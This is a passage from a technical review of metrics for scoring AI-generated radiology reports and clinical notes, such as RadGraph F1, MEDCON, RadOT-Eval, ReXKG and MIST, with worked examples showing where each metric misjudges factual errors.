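- **Simple**: an item is an entity with its type. Relations play no part.
- **Partial**: the item also records whether the entity has a relation, but not which one.
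- **Complete**: the item also records the relation's label and the entity at its other end. An entity without a relation is listed with its type alone.

The paper writes out these lists for a short report, and there an entity counts as having a relation only if the relation starts from it. Applied to the worked example, that convention gives:

| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | Simple | Partial | Complete |
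|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct rewording | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The rewording scores anywhere from 0.18 to 0.55, although the text and annotation stay the same. If the program also counts relations that end at an entity, the partial score rises from 0.36 to 0.55.

Differences of this size also occur in real tests. On the same chest X-ray test set, the best generator in the study scored 37.1 on the simple variant, 34.7 on the partial and 23.5 on the complete. Delbrouck and colleagues also report that 20.4% of generated relations were correct under the complete rule and 38.7% under the partial rule. The two percentages come from different generators, each trained on the rule used to score it, so the counting rule alone may not explain the gap.

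Many papers don't make it obvious which variant they use. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the partial variant, computed with the newer RadGraph-XL extractor, as "RadGraph F1". *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* uses the average of entity and relation F1 for evaluation, but trains its generator on the average of all three variants.

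*Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a looser "RadGraph-ER" score, in which an entity counts only if it is in at least one valid relation. Taken literally, this rule would ignore "No pneumothorax" in the worked example, whereas the partial variant of Delbrouck and colleagues counts it. Two published RadGraph scores are comparable only if they use the same variant and extractor.

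They should also cover the same kind of report. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies*, used the score on summaries of CT and MRI reports, although the extractor was trained only on chest X-ray reports. One radiologist reviewed the extracted entities, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested the score "only subjectively". One type of summariser scored 43.0 on chest X-rays and 15.9 on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Its word overlap with the references also fell, from 51.7 to 33.9, so the abdominal summaries probably differed more from what the radiologists wrote, but it is unknown how much the extractor contributed to the drop in score.

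### Does extractor error put a ceiling on the score?

In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) tested the report generator RadVLM on 3,000 chest X-rays and found an average RadGraph F1 of 0.251. Alzughaibi argues that even a faithful report would score well below 1 in practice, because the extractor's own F1 is only about 0.73 to 0.82.

This argument confuses two comparisons. The extractor's F1 shows how well its graph agrees with a *radiologist's* graph of the same text. RadGraph F1 compares two graphs that both come from the extractor. If the candidate is an exact copy of the reference, the extractor produces the same graph twice, including any mistakes, and the score is 1. (The figures of 0.73 and 0.82 also apply only to relations, and the extractor does better on entities.)

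The extractor limits the score of a *reworded* text because it may understand one phrasing and misread the other. A better extractor would remove only part of this limit. In the worked example, the correct rewording gets only 0.27 even though the annotation is assumed to be perfect, mostly because the score requires identical words.

Even the difference between singular and plural can matter, because strict word matching treats "effusion" and "effusions" as different entities. In one of Alzughaibi's sample cases, the radiologist wrote "No pleural effusions or pneumothoraces" and RadVLM wrote "pleural effusion" after "without".

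A completely correct report can score between 0.2 and 0.3, so RadVLM's average of 0.251 doesn't necessarily mean that it got only a quarter of the facts right. Alzughaibi, however, takes scores in that range to mean that the generator preserved only a minority of the content. RadVLM did make mistakes. A radiologist who reviewed 100 of its reports noted that about 23 missed subtle or borderline abnormalities and about 6 gave the wrong side. The average score doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from such errors and how much from wording.

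### HeadCT-ONE: translate the words first

One fix is to replace synonyms with a standard term before comparing the graphs. *HeadCT-ONE* (Acosta, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for reports on head CT scans, using an *ontology*, an organised list of concepts in which different names for the same thing share an entry.

Their method has three steps:

1. **Extract.** A trained model finds entities and relations, much as RadGraph does. Words such as "acute" or "small" get their own type, "descriptor".
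2. **Map.** Software assigns each observation and body part to the ontology term with the most similar embedding. GPT-4 sorts the descriptors into categories. "Hematoma" and "bleed" both become "hemorrhage", for example.
3. **Compare.** The score is again the average of an entity F1 and a relation F1, but users can give some items more weight than others.

To test it, Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 400 real reports. One version of each report kept the meaning but changed the wording, and another contained one to three errors. The table gives the average score of each version against the original. "Present findings only" means that absent findings, body parts and descriptors had no separate weight.

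| Score | Correct rewording | Version with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.426 | 0.341 | 0.085 |
| HeadCT-ONE without the ontology | 0.310 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| HeadCT-ONE | 0.631 | 0.558 | 0.073 |
| HeadCT-ONE without the ontology, present findings only | 0.440 | 0.241 | 0.199 |
| HeadCT-ONE, present findings only | 0.719 | 0.477 | 0.242 |

The ontology roughly doubled the score for correct rewordings, from 0.310 to 0.631. The extractor was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that differences in wording, and not just extraction errors, keep the scores of faithful reports low.

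But the reports with errors gained almost as much. With equal weights, the score difference between correct and incorrect reports is slightly smaller for HeadCT-ONE (0.073) than for RadGraph F1 (0.085). Most of the improvement comes from weighting present findings, which gives a difference of 0.199 without any ontology. Mapping to the ontology adds about 0.04.

With that weighting, however, the difference was only 0.062 when the inserted errors concerned body parts. Putting all the weight on anatomy raised it to 0.138, but errors in descriptors then made a difference of just 0.032. Users therefore have to decide in advance which kind of mistake matters most.

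Another test compared reports from 20 hospital sites. Pairs of normal reports from different sites averaged 0.429 on HeadCT-ONE with equal weights and 0.328 on RadGraph F1. Mapping can't raise the score much when one radiologist lists five normal structures and another lists ten.

With weight only on present findings, the average score for pairs of normal reports rose to 0.903, and the average for a normal report paired with an abnormal one was zero. A normal report should contain no present findings, so the test mostly checks whether that list is empty. At one site the list wasn't empty, because the extractor mistook "aeration" in a phrase about normal aeration for a finding.

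A senior radiology resident also judged which of the rewritten reports contained clinically significant errors. The average RadGraph F1 was almost the same for reports with such errors (0.371) and without them (0.366). HeadCT-ONE with extra weight on ten findings separated the two groups much better, averaging 0.409 for reports with such errors and 0.706 for those without. However, this result rests on one reader and on errors that a language model inserted, which may differ from those that actual report generators make.

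Merging synonyms can also erase real distinctions. The ontology treats "mass" and "tumor" as synonyms of "lesion", so a report that calls an unexplained lesion a tumor would match one that does not. Similarly, "5 mm" and "10 cm" are both numeric sizes, so a comparison that uses only that category would miss a twentyfold difference.

### RadOT-Eval: match whole statements approximately

*RadOT-Eval* replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, splits each report into statements and fills in a form for each, with fields for the finding, the body part, whether the finding is present, its severity and so on. For every possible pair of statements, the program then computes a cost:

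cost = 0.25 × finding + 0.20 × body part + 0.40 × presence + 0.15 × wording

Each term ranges from 0 (the statements agree) to 1 (they disagree completely). For example, the wording term is 1 minus the fraction of distinct words across the two statements that appear in both.

In the worked example, suppose the language model records the same finding, "pleural effusion", and the same body part for both "Small left pleural effusion" and "Minor fluid in the left pleural space". The statements then differ only in wording. They share 2 of 9 distinct words, so the cost is 0.15 × 7/9, or about 0.12. The statement with the wrong side has a cost of 0.19 or 0.26, depending on whether the form stores "left pleura" as two labels or one, so the correct text is now closer to the reference.

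This depends heavily on how the language model fills in the form, because synonyms now have to be resolved during extraction rather than comparison. If the model records "pleural fluid" as a separate finding, the distance to the correct rewording rises to about 0.31, and the wrong report is closer again.

Next, the program aligns the statements by *optimal transport*. Each report has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its statements. The program moves the weight from the reference statements to the candidate statements in the way that minimizes the total cost, where each move contributes the amount of weight moved times the cost above. An added term favors spreading some weight over several plausible partners, so a long sentence in one report can align with two short ones in the other.

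The method must move all of the reference graph's weight to the candidate graph. If the candidate leaves out the effusion, the effusion's weight has to move to unrelated statements, such as "No pneumothorax". An omission therefore appears as a distant or scattered match rather than as an unmatched item.

The program compares severity, uncertainty, devices, other modifiers and change over time only after this alignment. If one report describes an opacity as improved and the other describes it as unchanged, the two statements should still form a pair, so that the disagreement about change is visible. A regression model then converts these disagreements, along with features such as the number of statements, into a predicted error burden. Its constraints ensure that more disagreement never lowers the prediction.

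The researchers fitted the system on the 200 report pairs in ReXVal and tested it, unchanged, on 100 pairs from another dataset, RadEvalX. They measured agreement with human error counts using *Spearman correlation*, which, like Kendall's tau, compares two rankings on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Method | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.285 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
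| Average transport cost alone | 0.339 | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| Number of statements in the reference | 0.474 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| Full RadOT-Eval | 0.715 | 0.548 | 0.399 |

The full system did much better than RadGraph F1, but soft matching accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The average transport cost alone reached 0.339 for all errors. Most of the gain came from comparing details after alignment, looking at the worst mismatches as well as the average, and counting statements.

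The third row shows that report length can distort the test's results. The number of statements in the reference predicts the total number of errors better than RadGraph F1 does, even though this count ignores the candidate, because longer reports offer more opportunities for mistakes. After the researchers controlled for this count, RadOT-Eval's correlation with insignificant errors fell from 0.399 to 0.077, so that result mostly reflects length. Its correlation with significant errors barely changed, from 0.548 to 0.529. The range of uncertainty for significant errors is still wide (0.395 to 0.677) because the test has only 100 pairs.

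In a larger test with artificial errors, RadOT-Eval assigned a higher risk to the corrupted report in 99% of cases. This result is less informative than it seems because the "clean" comparison was between a report and an identical copy of itself, so even a simple word count would detect most of the differences.

### ReXKG: one graph for all of a generator's reports

The scores so far compare one report with another. Zhang and colleagues built ReXKG to test whether, across thousands of reports, a generator uses the same range of findings, details and connections as radiologists. Several members of the team also worked on HeadCT-ONE.

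ReXKG extracts entities and relations from every report in a collection and merges them into a single graph. It combines synonyms using UMLS identifiers, so "pulmonary" and "lung" become one node, and then merges remaining nodes whose embeddings are very similar. It labels each link between nodes (an *edge*) with the number of times it occurs, and drops links that occur fewer than five times. The result resembles a medical knowledge graph, but it describes what the reports mention, which may not be medically true.

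Zhang and colleagues then compare the generator's graph with one from radiologists' reports in three ways:

- **Nodes.** For each node in the radiologists' graph, the program finds the most similar node in the generator's graph. The score is the average similarity.
- **Edges.** For each node, the program computes the Pearson correlation between the link counts in the two graphs. Nodes with more links have more weight in the average.
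- **Subgraphs.** The program takes the most important 10% of small subgraphs, which in this study were linked pairs of nodes. It measures how well the generator's graph covers them, and frequent pairs count for more.

The subgraph score gives half its credit for the nodes and half for the link. If a generator mentions both "effusion" and "pleural" but never connects them, that pair still gets 0.5, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the generator reproduced 80% of the connections.

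The benchmark was a graph from about 24,000 Stanford chest X-ray studies. To see what a good score looks like, Zhang and colleagues first compared the benchmark with graphs from two other sets of radiologists' reports. A second set from Stanford scored 0.970 for nodes, 0.971 for edges and 0.981 for subgraphs. Reports from Boston scored 0.928, 0.819 and 0.950.

All six generators did worse. RadFM, trained on many kinds of medical images, scored 0.800 for nodes, 0.601 for edges and about 0.73 for subgraphs. MedVersa, also trained on varied data, had the best edge and subgraph scores, at 0.748 and 0.806. Its edge score was not far below that of the Boston radiologists, so part of its gap probably reflects differences between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the generators' poor results on medical devices. The generators were trained on Boston reports, and the Stanford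 reports contain rare devices and local names, such as "keofeed" for a feeding tube.

The node score also depends on the size of the collection. A graph built from 100 of the radiologists' own studies scored 0.769, below RadFM's score from the full set, while one built from 10,000 scored 0.977. A small collection would therefore lower the score even for writers who know the medical vocabulary.

More fundamentally, ReXKG doesn't measure whether any individual report is correct. Shuffling a generator's reports so that every patient got another patient's report would leave the combined graph and all three scores unchanged. ReXKG can show what a generator rarely or never mentions, but it can't replace comparing reports patient by patient.

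Used in that way, it showed that the generators attached fewer severity and location words to their findings than radiologists did. They called opacities "mild" or "moderate" but not "severe" or "subtle", and most gave no severity for consolidation. Many also left out measurements for conditions such as calcification and effusion. One of them, CheXagent, gave sizes for tubes and lines but never for a disorder. How often a generator gave measurements for a condition was closely correlated with how often its training reports did.

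The generators also used words such as "unchanged" and "improved", although none had access to an earlier image, so any such comparison was unsupported.

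## What does counting shared medical concepts capture?

A document graph records the links between findings and whether each finding is present. A simpler kind of score ignores both and compares only the medical concepts that two texts mention. It needs a vocabulary such as the UMLS and a program that looks words up in it, but no annotated graphs, so it can cover almost any subject in a visit note.

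The best-known score of this kind is MEDCON. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, introduced it along with a public collection of 207 role-played visits, each with a transcript and a note that experts had checked. MEDCON has four steps:

1. QuickUMLS looks for UMLS concepts in the candidate and the reference.
2. The program keeps concepts about anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology. It discards the rest, which includes procedures, people and dates.
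3. It lists each remaining identifier once per note, however often the note mentions it.
4. It computes F1 from the two lists.

According to a footnote in the paper, the concepts have no weights and no "assertion status", which marks whether a condition is present, absent or uncertain. A headache therefore counts as much as a heart attack, and "no headache" counts the same as "headache".

### A transcript scores almost as well as a note

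Yim and colleagues compared note generators with some deliberately crude baselines on 40 of the visits. These are some of the results, out of 100:

| Text compared with the reference note | ROUGE-1 | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Note by GPT-4 | 51.76 | 57.78 |
| The whole transcript, unedited | 32.84 | 55.65 |
| Note by BART, an older model trained on these notes | 53.46 | 48.23 |
| Another patient's note | 43.87 | 33.30 |

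The unedited transcript scores within about 2 points of GPT-4, although it would not be acceptable as a clinical note. It is more than twice as long as the average reference note, but small talk contains few medical concepts, so the extra text presumably lowers precision only slightly. The dataset also favours this baseline, because annotators had removed from the notes much of the text that the transcripts did not support.

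For the last row, a program searched the training visits for the transcript with the most similar set of concepts and returned that patient's note. Even the wrong patient's note gets a MEDCON score of 33 because patients with similar complaints share symptoms, body parts and drugs, so a score of 33 doesn't mean that a third of the facts are right.

### UMLS Concept F1 and factENT

UMLS Concept F1 is a newer version of the same idea. It keeps MEDCON's choice of semantic types but extracts the concepts with MedCAT instead of QuickUMLS. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical 2025* (Damm, Pakull and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a competition for software that captions medical images. The organisers ranked entries by the average of six scores, so concept overlap made up a sixth of the overall score. Another sixth came from AlignScore, which uses a trained model to assess whether the reference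 supports the claims in the candidate.

UMLS Concept F1 and AlignScore can favour different systems. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Low-Rank Adapted Vision–Language Models for Radiology Image Captioning*, Hoque, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested ten captioning models on the competition's dataset. LLaVA-Mistral-7B had the best UMLS Concept F1, at 0.154, and an AlignScore of 0.081. Qwen 2-VL had the best AlignScore, at 0.109, but its published averages imply a UMLS Concept F1 of about 0.075.

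All of these values are low, partly because the captions average only 21 words. If the candidate and the reference each contain three concepts, a single match gives 0.33. A model could then reach 0.154 by matching one concept in slightly under half of its captions and none in the others.

An older score, factENT, compares entities by their words, without identifiers. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* defines it as an F1 over the entities that a trained recogniser finds in each report. In the paper's own example, the reference rules out a left pleural effusion, while the candidate describes one that has grown. The candidate still scores 33.3 out of 100, all of it from a false statement, because the entities "pleural" and "effusion" are the only ones that match.

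A second version, factENTNLI, therefore rejects a matching entity if its sentence contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report. This removes both matches in the example. But the model that detects contradictions also makes mistakes, and correctly classified 77.8% of the radiology sentence pairs in a test.

### Two different notes with a perfect score

Here are two invented notes about the same patient:

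- **Reference:** "Denies chest pain. Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, dose 2 mg. Stroke in 2009. Mother had breast cancer."
- **Candidate:** "Reports chest pain. Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, dose 5 mg. Stroke in 2024. Aunt had breast cancer."

Suppose QuickUMLS finds the same five concepts in both: chest pain, warfarin, atrial fibrillation, stroke and breast cancer. Then:

MEDCON = 2 × 5 / (5 + 5) = 1

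The score is perfect, but the candidate has four errors:

| Fact | Reference | Candidate | Why the score misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Absent | Present | The set does not record presence or absence |
| Dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 2 mg | 5 mg | Numbers are outside the chosen semantic types |
| Date of the stroke | 2009 | 2024 | So are dates |
| Relative with breast cancer | Mother | Aunt | So are family members |

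The first error could send the patient to an emergency department, and the second could cause serious bleeding. Simple word overlap at least detects a change, because the notes share only 14 of their 18 words, which gives a score of 0.78.

Keeping more semantic types would reveal the change from "mother" to "aunt", but the set of concepts still wouldn't record which relative had which disease. If one note reads "Mother had breast cancer, father had a stroke" and the other swaps the two diagnoses, their sets are identical. The UMLS does have ready-made concepts for some of these facts, such as a family history of breast cancer, but they only help if the note uses nearly the same words as the vocabulary.

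### A test with planted errors

In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven types of error, one at a time, in the 40 ACI-Bench notes from the table above and compared each altered note with its original. They work at Suki AI, which makes note-writing software.

Their substitute for MEDCON did not change, to three decimal places, for nine of the eleven types, including an invented normal examination finding and a swapped sex. Its largest average drop, 0.037, came from deleting a descriptive phrase. The largest drops for ROUGE-1 and BERTScore were also small, at 0.030 and 0.023.

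The substitute used a list of medical words, plus phrases for doses and laboratory results, instead of the UMLS. The real MEDCON score might have changed in response to an invented examination finding if the finding named a new body part. It would still miss the swapped sex, because words such as "male" and "female" are outside MEDCON's semantic types. Several of the planted errors also put text in the wrong section, and a score that pools concepts from the whole note doesn't depend on where they appear.

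Gupta and colleagues also found problems in the reference notes themselves. Clinicians reviewed every sentence in the notes and every fact from the transcripts. They found that 32 of the 40 notes contained at least one hallucination, and all 40 left out something relevant from the visit. Overall, 5.4% of the sentences had a hallucination and 17.8% of the facts were wrongly missing. A more complete generated note can therefore lose precision on MEDCON by including facts that the reference left out.

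I consider the hallucination count less certain than the omission count. The final reviewer could see what a language model had flagged, and at that stage the number of hallucinated sentences rose from 44 to 102, while omissions rose only from 334 to 368. Yim and colleagues had also deliberately left some unsupported details in the notes, such as "type II" after "diabetes", where removing them would have damaged the text.

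### Synonyms count, related terms do not

Because listed synonyms share an identifier, MEDCON gives "heart attack" full credit for "myocardial infarction", whereas factENT and RadGraph F1 find different words.

Critics who say that MEDCON handles synonyms poorly are partly right. The comparison step handles them well, but QuickUMLS first has to recognise both phrases. For example, "enlarged heart" is a UMLS name for cardiomegaly. The closest match in "the heart is enlarged" is "heart is enlarged", and the two phrases have 9 of their 18 distinct three-letter pieces in common. That gives a similarity of 0.50, below QuickUMLS's default threshold of 0.7, so the program may find only "heart". MEDCON therefore handles alternative names but often misses descriptions. A larger vocabulary or a better entity linker could narrow this gap without changing the formula.

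The formula itself gives no credit for related concepts. "Pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" have separate identifiers, so if the reference has one and the candidate has the other, they match no better than "pneumonia" and "migraine" would. The candidate loses precision for the concept that the reference lacks and recall for the one it failed to name. Giving partial credit requires a measure of how close two concepts are.

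### Concepts and claims on the same notes

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, scored every note by both concept overlap and whole statements, so we can check whether concept overlap, though crude, leads to the same conclusions as the statement-based score.

The method is meant to restore information that a draft note left out. A language model builds a graph of concepts from the visit transcript, and a program looks for each concept in the draft, accepting either the exact name or a sufficiently similar embedding. For each missing concept, a language model receives the name and up to two passages from the transcript, and must add a short sentence to the draft if the passages support it.

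They tested this on 45 real rehabilitation sessions and the same 40 ACI-Bench visits. The first score was MEDCON's recall, the share of the clinician's concepts that the generated note contains. The second, from a method called FactEHR, was the share of the clinician's atomic claims that the generated note supports, as judged by a language model. For five of the 13 conditions, the table shows the recall of the draft in per cent and the gain from revision in percentage points:

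| Notes and draft model | Draft, concept recall | Draft, claim recall | Concept gain | Claim gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation, Qwen2.5-72B | 37.57 | 27.13 | 5.38 | 7.08 |
| Rehabilitation, GPT-5 Pro | 48.59 | 43.37 | 2.67 | 3.24 |
| Rehabilitation, GPT-5 Pro, revised by Qwen3-235B | 48.59 | 43.37 | 4.35 | 1.72 |
| ACI-Bench, Qwen3-235B | 60.42 | 82.89 | 5.03 | 2.02 |
| ACI-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B, prompt with examples | 66.23 | 78.35 | 2.19 | 5.83 |

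Both kinds of recall rose in all 13 conditions. For each dataset and prompt, they also ranked the draft models in the same order.

Concept recall and claim recall did not agree on how much the revision helped. Kendall's tau between the two gains is about -0.09 across the 13 conditions, so the gain on one score barely predicts the gain on the other. The conditions are few and share models and visits, but the disagreement affects practical choices. Concept recall suggests that Qwen3-235B should revise GPT-5 Pro's drafts, while claim recall suggests that GPT-5 Pro should revise its own.

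On ACI-Bench, adding two complete example notes from that collection to the prompt raised the concept recall of Qwen2.5-72B's drafts by 7.9 points, but raised claim recall by only 1.5. The examples probably taught the model to use the collection's vocabulary, which increases a string-matching score more than a score based on meaning. The revision method may have a similar advantage, because it tells the model to name each missing concept.

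MEDCON is also a poor fit for rehabilitation notes. Hossain and colleagues point out that it excludes procedures and activities, which make up most of what a therapist writes.

Researchers normally report F1, which combines recall and precision, and precision fell in every condition. For the rehabilitation notes written without examples, the revision lowered average MEDCON F1 from 18.82 to 17.46 and claim-based F1 from 26.75 to 25.44.

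The two kinds of score agree on that as well because both treat the therapist's note as complete, though half of those notes have 140 words or fewer. Hossain and colleagues used a language model to check 4,703 added claims against the transcripts, and it found support for 75.0%. The remaining quarter may include both invented claims and supported claims that the model overlooked, so the revision probably added some errors along with the missing facts.

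### More medical terms do not mean better reasoning

A related measure counts medical concepts without comparing them with a reference. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a count could show when to trust an AI system's diagnosis. They defined *concept density* as the share of words and numbers in an output that belong to selected types of UMLS concept, such as diseases, symptoms, body parts and procedures.

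The system diagnosed 551 simulated patients based on hospital records and got 499 right. The researchers measured how well density separated correct from incorrect cases using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher density than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

For the system's written reasoning, the AUC was 0.426, meaning that incorrect cases tended to have more medical terms, but the difference was not statistically significant. Further analysis suggested that the density of medical terms partly reflected which examinations and tests the system had carried out, so the result doesn't show that heavy use of medical terms is a sign of error.

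For the much shorter final diagnosis, density did have some value (AUC 0.674). It worked much better to have the system diagnose each patient five times and measure how similar its answers were (AUC 0.860).

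## Can knowledge-graph embeddings recognise the same finding in other words?

Embeddings allow partial credit for related concepts, such as "bacterial pneumonia" where the reference has "pneumonia". Each concept's embedding is a vector, and a program compares two concepts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

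The vectors can come from the links in a medical knowledge graph or from the words in each concept's names and definitions. MIST, which scores clinical notes, uses the links, while RaTEScore, which scores radiology reports, relies on the text. So far, there is better evidence for using the text.

### How a graph becomes a set of vectors

A program can store a knowledge graph as a list of *triples*, each with a head concept, a relation and a tail concept, such as "pneumonia, is located in, lung". TransE, one of the simplest embedding methods, gives every concept and every relation a vector. It adjusts them until head plus relation lies near the tail:

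distance = size of (head + relation - tail)

Suppose "pneumonia" is (1, 2) and "is located in" is (3, -1). Their sum is (4, 1). With the distance added up over the two coordinates, three possible tails compare as follows:

| Tail | Vector | Distance from (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| lung | (4, 1) | 0 |
| heart | (5, 1) | 1 |
| aspirin | (0, 5) | 8 |

The graph contains only true triples, so the training program makes false ones by replacing the head or tail with a random concept. For each true triple and its *corrupted* partner, it computes a penalty:

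penalty = the larger of 0 and (true distance - corrupted distance + margin)

With a margin of 3, "pneumonia is located in heart" gives 0 - 1 + 3 = 2, so the program moves the vectors to put heart further away. "Pneumonia is located in aspirin" gives 0 - 8 + 3 = -5, which is negative, so the penalty is 0 and this example doesn't change the vectors.

Most random replacements are as easy to reject as aspirin. Cai and Wang (2017), in *KBGAN*, argue that a model trained mostly on such easy cases will probably learn what type of thing each concept is and little else. They therefore train two models against each other. A generator picks one triple from a batch of random corrupted triples, favouring those it scores as plausible, and a second model, such as TransE, trains on that triple. The generator gets a higher reward if the second model gives the false triple a small distance, so it learns to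 pick false triples that look true. The finished embedding comes from the second model.

The method improved embeddings on three general-purpose graphs. Ben Abacha and colleagues used it to embed UMLS concepts for MIST, but they didn't report a separate test of whether medical synonyms had similar vectors.

### Different diseases can be neighbours

TransE can place different diseases together for a simple reason. If the graph records that influenza and pneumonia are both respiratory infections, training pushes both towards the same point:

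influenza ≈ respiratory infection - "is a"

pneumonia ≈ respiratory infection - "is a"

An overactive and an underactive thyroid are both thyroid disorders, so only their other links and the corrupted triples can separate their embeddings.

Mao and Fung (2020), in *Use of word and graph embedding to measure semantic relatedness*, observed this effect with a graph convolutional network, which builds each concept's vector from its neighbours in the graph. Influenza was much closer to pneumonia, with which it shares a parent in the graph, than to atherosclerosis (hardened arteries), which is five links away. This is reasonable for finding related diseases, but in a score it gives credit to a note that names the wrong infection.

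Mao and Fung also compared cosines with experts' ratings of nearly 500 pairs of medical terms. The experts rated some pairs for similarity (how alike two concepts are) and others for relatedness, which also covers pairs such as "heart" and "heart failure". The table gives the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the ratings.

| Method | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.188 | 0.123 |
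| Number of links between the concepts | 0.354 | 0.309 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.404 | 0.346 |
| BioWordVec, which embeds the words in UMLS names | 0.618 | 0.577 |
| BioWordVec and the graph network together | 0.629 | 0.590 |

TransE did worse than counting links, and the graph added only about 0.01 to the result from the words alone. The graph had only hierarchical links, which suits TransE badly because every concept under the same parent has the same target. MIST's vectors come from a different training method, so they may be better than these TransE vectors.

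Richer graphs don't remove the problem. Chang, Balažević and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmark and Best Practices for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained five models on SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, with 170 types of relation. With one of them, TransE, 98% of known cause-and-effect pairs, mostly two disorders, had a higher cosine than 95% of random pairs from the same categories. A high cosine can therefore mean that one disease causes the other, and a note that reports the cause is not interchangeable with one that reports the effect.

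Cosine can also miss what a model has learned. In a model called ComplEx, only 0.1% of pairs linking a causative agent, such as a chemical, to the disorder it causes passed the cosine test. Yet when Chang and colleagues gave ComplEx two concepts linked this way and had it rank the possible relations, it ranked the right one first 82% of the time. The embedding contained the information, but recovering it required the relation vectors, which a cosine between two concepts doesn't use.

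Recognising that two terms mean the same thing was hard even with those vectors. The group of relations that includes "same as", "possibly equivalent to" and "is a" made up more than half of the test triples. RotatE, which represents a relation as a rotation, ranked the correct relation first for 72% of the triples in this group, compared with at least 94% in every other group. ComplEx did so for 42% of this group. Scoring generated text requires telling these relations apart, because a "same as" match should get full credit and an "is a" match only partial credit.

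### MIST: the formula and a problem with it

MIST begins by finding UMLS concepts in both texts with scispaCy and MedCAT, so it inherits their linking errors. It then looks up each concept's graph vector. Ben Abacha and colleagues print this formula, where *S* is the set of candidate concepts and *R* is the set of reference concepts:

MIST = (1 / number of concepts in *R*) × sum, over each concept in *S*, of its highest cosine with any concept in *R*

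So the program searches for a partner for every *candidate* concept, but divides by the number of *reference* concepts.

Suppose the reference contains pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. The candidate omits the allergy but mentions pneumonia in three ways, which the software links to three concepts. The cosines here are invented:

| Candidate concept | Closest reference concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
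| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 1.00 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.90 |
| Lung infection | Pneumonia | 0.80 |

MIST = (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 1.35

The score is above 1 even though the note leaves out a potentially fatal allergy. If the candidate also wrongly adds asthma, which has a cosine similarity of 0.60 to pneumonia, the score rises to 1.65.

A true recall form starts from the reference and finds the best candidate match for each of *its* concepts. Pneumonia has a perfect match. If the allergy's best cosine is 0.10, then:

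recall form = (1.00 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.55

This can't exceed 1, and near-duplicates of pneumonia hardly affect it. Dividing the original sum by the number of candidate concepts would give a precision form, here 2.70 / 3 = 0.90. The printed formula is this precision form multiplied by the ratio of candidate concepts to reference concepts, so it rewards long notes.

Ben Abacha and colleagues call MIST "recall-oriented", which fits the recall form better than the printed one. Their released code may differ from the printed formula, so reproducing the published results requires checking which version the code computes. Neither version directly penalises hallucinations. An extra concept can never lower the score in the recall form, and it raises the score in the printed form whenever its best cosine is positive.

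### MIST against human fact counts

The 2023 study compared 21 scores with human judgments on seven datasets. For three of them, annotators counted facts:

- **MTS-Dialog:** 400 short summaries of doctor-patient conversations, averaging 15 words against 36 in the references.
- **MEDIQA-RRS:** 182 summaries of radiology reports, averaging 18 words.
- **Consult-Facts:** 54 long visit notes, averaging 203 words.

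For the other four datasets, annotators highlighted wrong and missing phrases in separate sections of visit notes: the history of the present illness, the assessment, the examination and the results. These datasets are much larger, with 540 to 3,397 pairs of texts each.

MIST can give some idea of how much a summary covers, but almost none of how much of the summary is wrong. On MTS-Dialog, its Pearson correlation was 0.46 with factual recall but only 0.02 with factual precision. Its correlation with the hallucination rate was 0.08, whereas a good score should have a clearly negative correlation.

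Two *ensembles* combine MIST with other scores. Each takes three scores and converts them to a common scale:

standardised score = (score - average over all the summaries) / standard deviation

Each ensemble standardises the scores from three metrics across the collection of notes, then averages them. MIST-Comb1 combines MIST, ROUGE-1 recall (the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains) and BERTScore. MIST-Comb2 replaces BERTScore with BLEURT, a language model trained to imitate human ratings. Because of the standardisation, a note's score depends on which other notes are in the collection.

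The table gives correlations with factual F1, where higher is better, and with the hallucination rate, where lower is better.

| Score | MTS-Dialog, F1 | MTS-Dialog, hallucination | Radiology, F1 | Radiology, hallucination | Long notes, F1 | Long notes, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.66 | -0.10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.57 | -0.22 | 0.79 | -0.39 |
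| BERTScore recall | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.58 | -0.21 | 0.78 | -0.37 |
| MIST-Comb1 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.66 | -0.19 | 0.72 | -0.26 |
| MIST-Comb2 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.65 | -0.23 | 0.75 | -0.33 |

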